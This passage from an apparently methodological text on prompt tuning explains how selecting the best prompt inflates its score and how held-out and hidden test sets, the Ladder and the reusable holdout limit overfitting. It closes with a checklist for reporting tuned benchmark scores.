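These figures are weaker evidence against reporting the winner's score than they seem, because the reference weights the templates almost equally. A winner that is truly better than the others will therefore exceed the reference even without any luck. The near-equal weights come from SIREN's rule with τ set to 1, under which two templates scoring 40 and 30 percent get weights of 52.5 and 47.5 percent.

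Zhang and colleagues recognise this and also compare each method with its own target. For the winner's score, the target is the expected quality of a template chosen for having the highest score. Against this target, the winner's score was too high by only 0.22 points on average, and it was on the correct side of the default in 165 of 176 cases, the same number as SIREN.

That second comparison probably understates the inflation. It simulates new samples by drawing from the existing pool and treats each template's score on the full pool as its true quality, so any luck the winner had on those items is counted as quality. The actual inflation is probably between 0.2 points and the 1 to 3 points in the table. In a simulated shortlist of 50 equally good templates and 500 items, where the true quality is known, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high.

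At its default setting, SIREN therefore estimates how well a team would do by picking almost at random from the shortlist, which few teams need to know. A team that intends to use the winner can get a more relevant estimate from repeated splits, or from SIREN with a much smaller τ. Either way, the team still needs items that the search hasn't used.

### When people use the same test set again and again

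A test split gives only one fair report, because once someone changes a template in response to its test score, the split becomes part of the probe data for the next version. The simplest protection is to reserve separate test questions for each release. An evaluator who expects to release two versions can divide the 600 test questions into two blocks of 300, which raises the margin of error for each release from 3.7 to 5.2 points.

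Test use is harder to limit on public leaderboards, because hundreds of entrants may submit to the same test. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a rule for this, called the Ladder. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and an entrant's first four templates score 70.4, 71.4, 69.1 and 72.6 percent. The leaderboard shows 70 after each of the first three and 72 after the fourth. The entrant never learns that the second template did slightly better than the first, so small lucky gains can't guide the next edit, but small real gains stay hidden too. The formal guarantee is also weak for small test sets, because the error it allows shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. With 600 items, the allowed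 error is about 12 points before applying the formula's other factors.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year, lets the evaluator ask many more questions about a test set. In a version adapted to prompts, a program holds the test split and scores each template on both the probe and test splits. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the probe score, which the evaluator already knows. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. The program stops answering once the allowance is used up.

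An evaluator can continue for a long time if their templates work about as well on new items, because they learn almost nothing about the test split. If the templates have overfitted, the evaluator finds out but soon uses up the allowance. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single item. This is practical with many thousands of test items, but with a few hundred, the noise would also hide the differences between templates. Both methods also assume that nobody can read the test items, since they only control leakage through scores.

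Benchmark organisers can meet that condition by keeping the items hidden. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles, has public, semi-private and private evaluation tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could be logged. The private tasks are for contest entries that run without internet access.

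A model may score lower on hidden tasks than on public ones because developers tuned on the public tasks, because the model saw them in training, or because the hidden tasks are harder. The gap may also be due to chance, since hidden sets are often small. If a model scores 80 percent on 400 public tasks and 73 percent on 100 hidden ones, the 95 percent margin of error on the 7-point gap is between 9 and 10 points. Organisers can make such gaps easier to interpret by assigning tasks to the sets at random or by matching the sets for difficulty.

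*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that most of the agent benchmarks it reviewed lacked an appropriate held-out set. Seven had no held-out set and no sign of plans to add one. The count was generous, because a benchmark passed if its designers had indicated that they would create such a set. These benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, which makes overfitting easier.

The review also covers whether the held-out tasks match what developers claim. New examples of the same task are enough to test a prompt for that task. If they claim that an agent works across many domains, such as web browsing and robotics, the evaluator needs to hold out whole domains.

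If a benchmark has no held-out set, an evaluator who wants to tune a prompt on it can create one with the protocol above. The test score won't be directly comparable with published scores on the full benchmark, because the items left for testing may be easier or harder than the full set. To compare other models or prompts, the evaluator has to run them on the same test items.

### What to report

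Readers can judge a tuned score only if they know how the evaluator reached it. This table shows an invented example of such a report for the passage questions.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Splits | 200 training, 200 probe and 600 test questions, divided at random by passage after removal of 36 duplicates; lists of items published |
| Number of templates tried | 31 on the probe split, of which 6 were written by hand and 25 by GEPA |
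| Tuning budget | 400 labelled questions; 6,200 runs on probe questions and about 400 on training questions |
| Seed prompt | "Read the passage and answer the question." |
| Final prompt | Full text, including demonstrations, with the extraction rule, model version and settings |
| Test runs | One for the final prompt and one for the seed prompt, both planned in advance |
| Test score and interval | 72.0 percent (432 of 600), 95 percent interval 67 to 77, from resampling whole passages; seed prompt 67.5 percent |

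The number of templates should include versions that the evaluator discarded after a quick look at their probe scores, because discarding them was part of the selection. An evaluator who reports the median over a fixed set of templates, as T0's developers did, can list the templates instead of describing how one was selected.

The interval in the table covers only the choice of test questions, not variation between searches. To measure that variation as well, the evaluator would have to run the search several times and report the test score of each resulting prompt.
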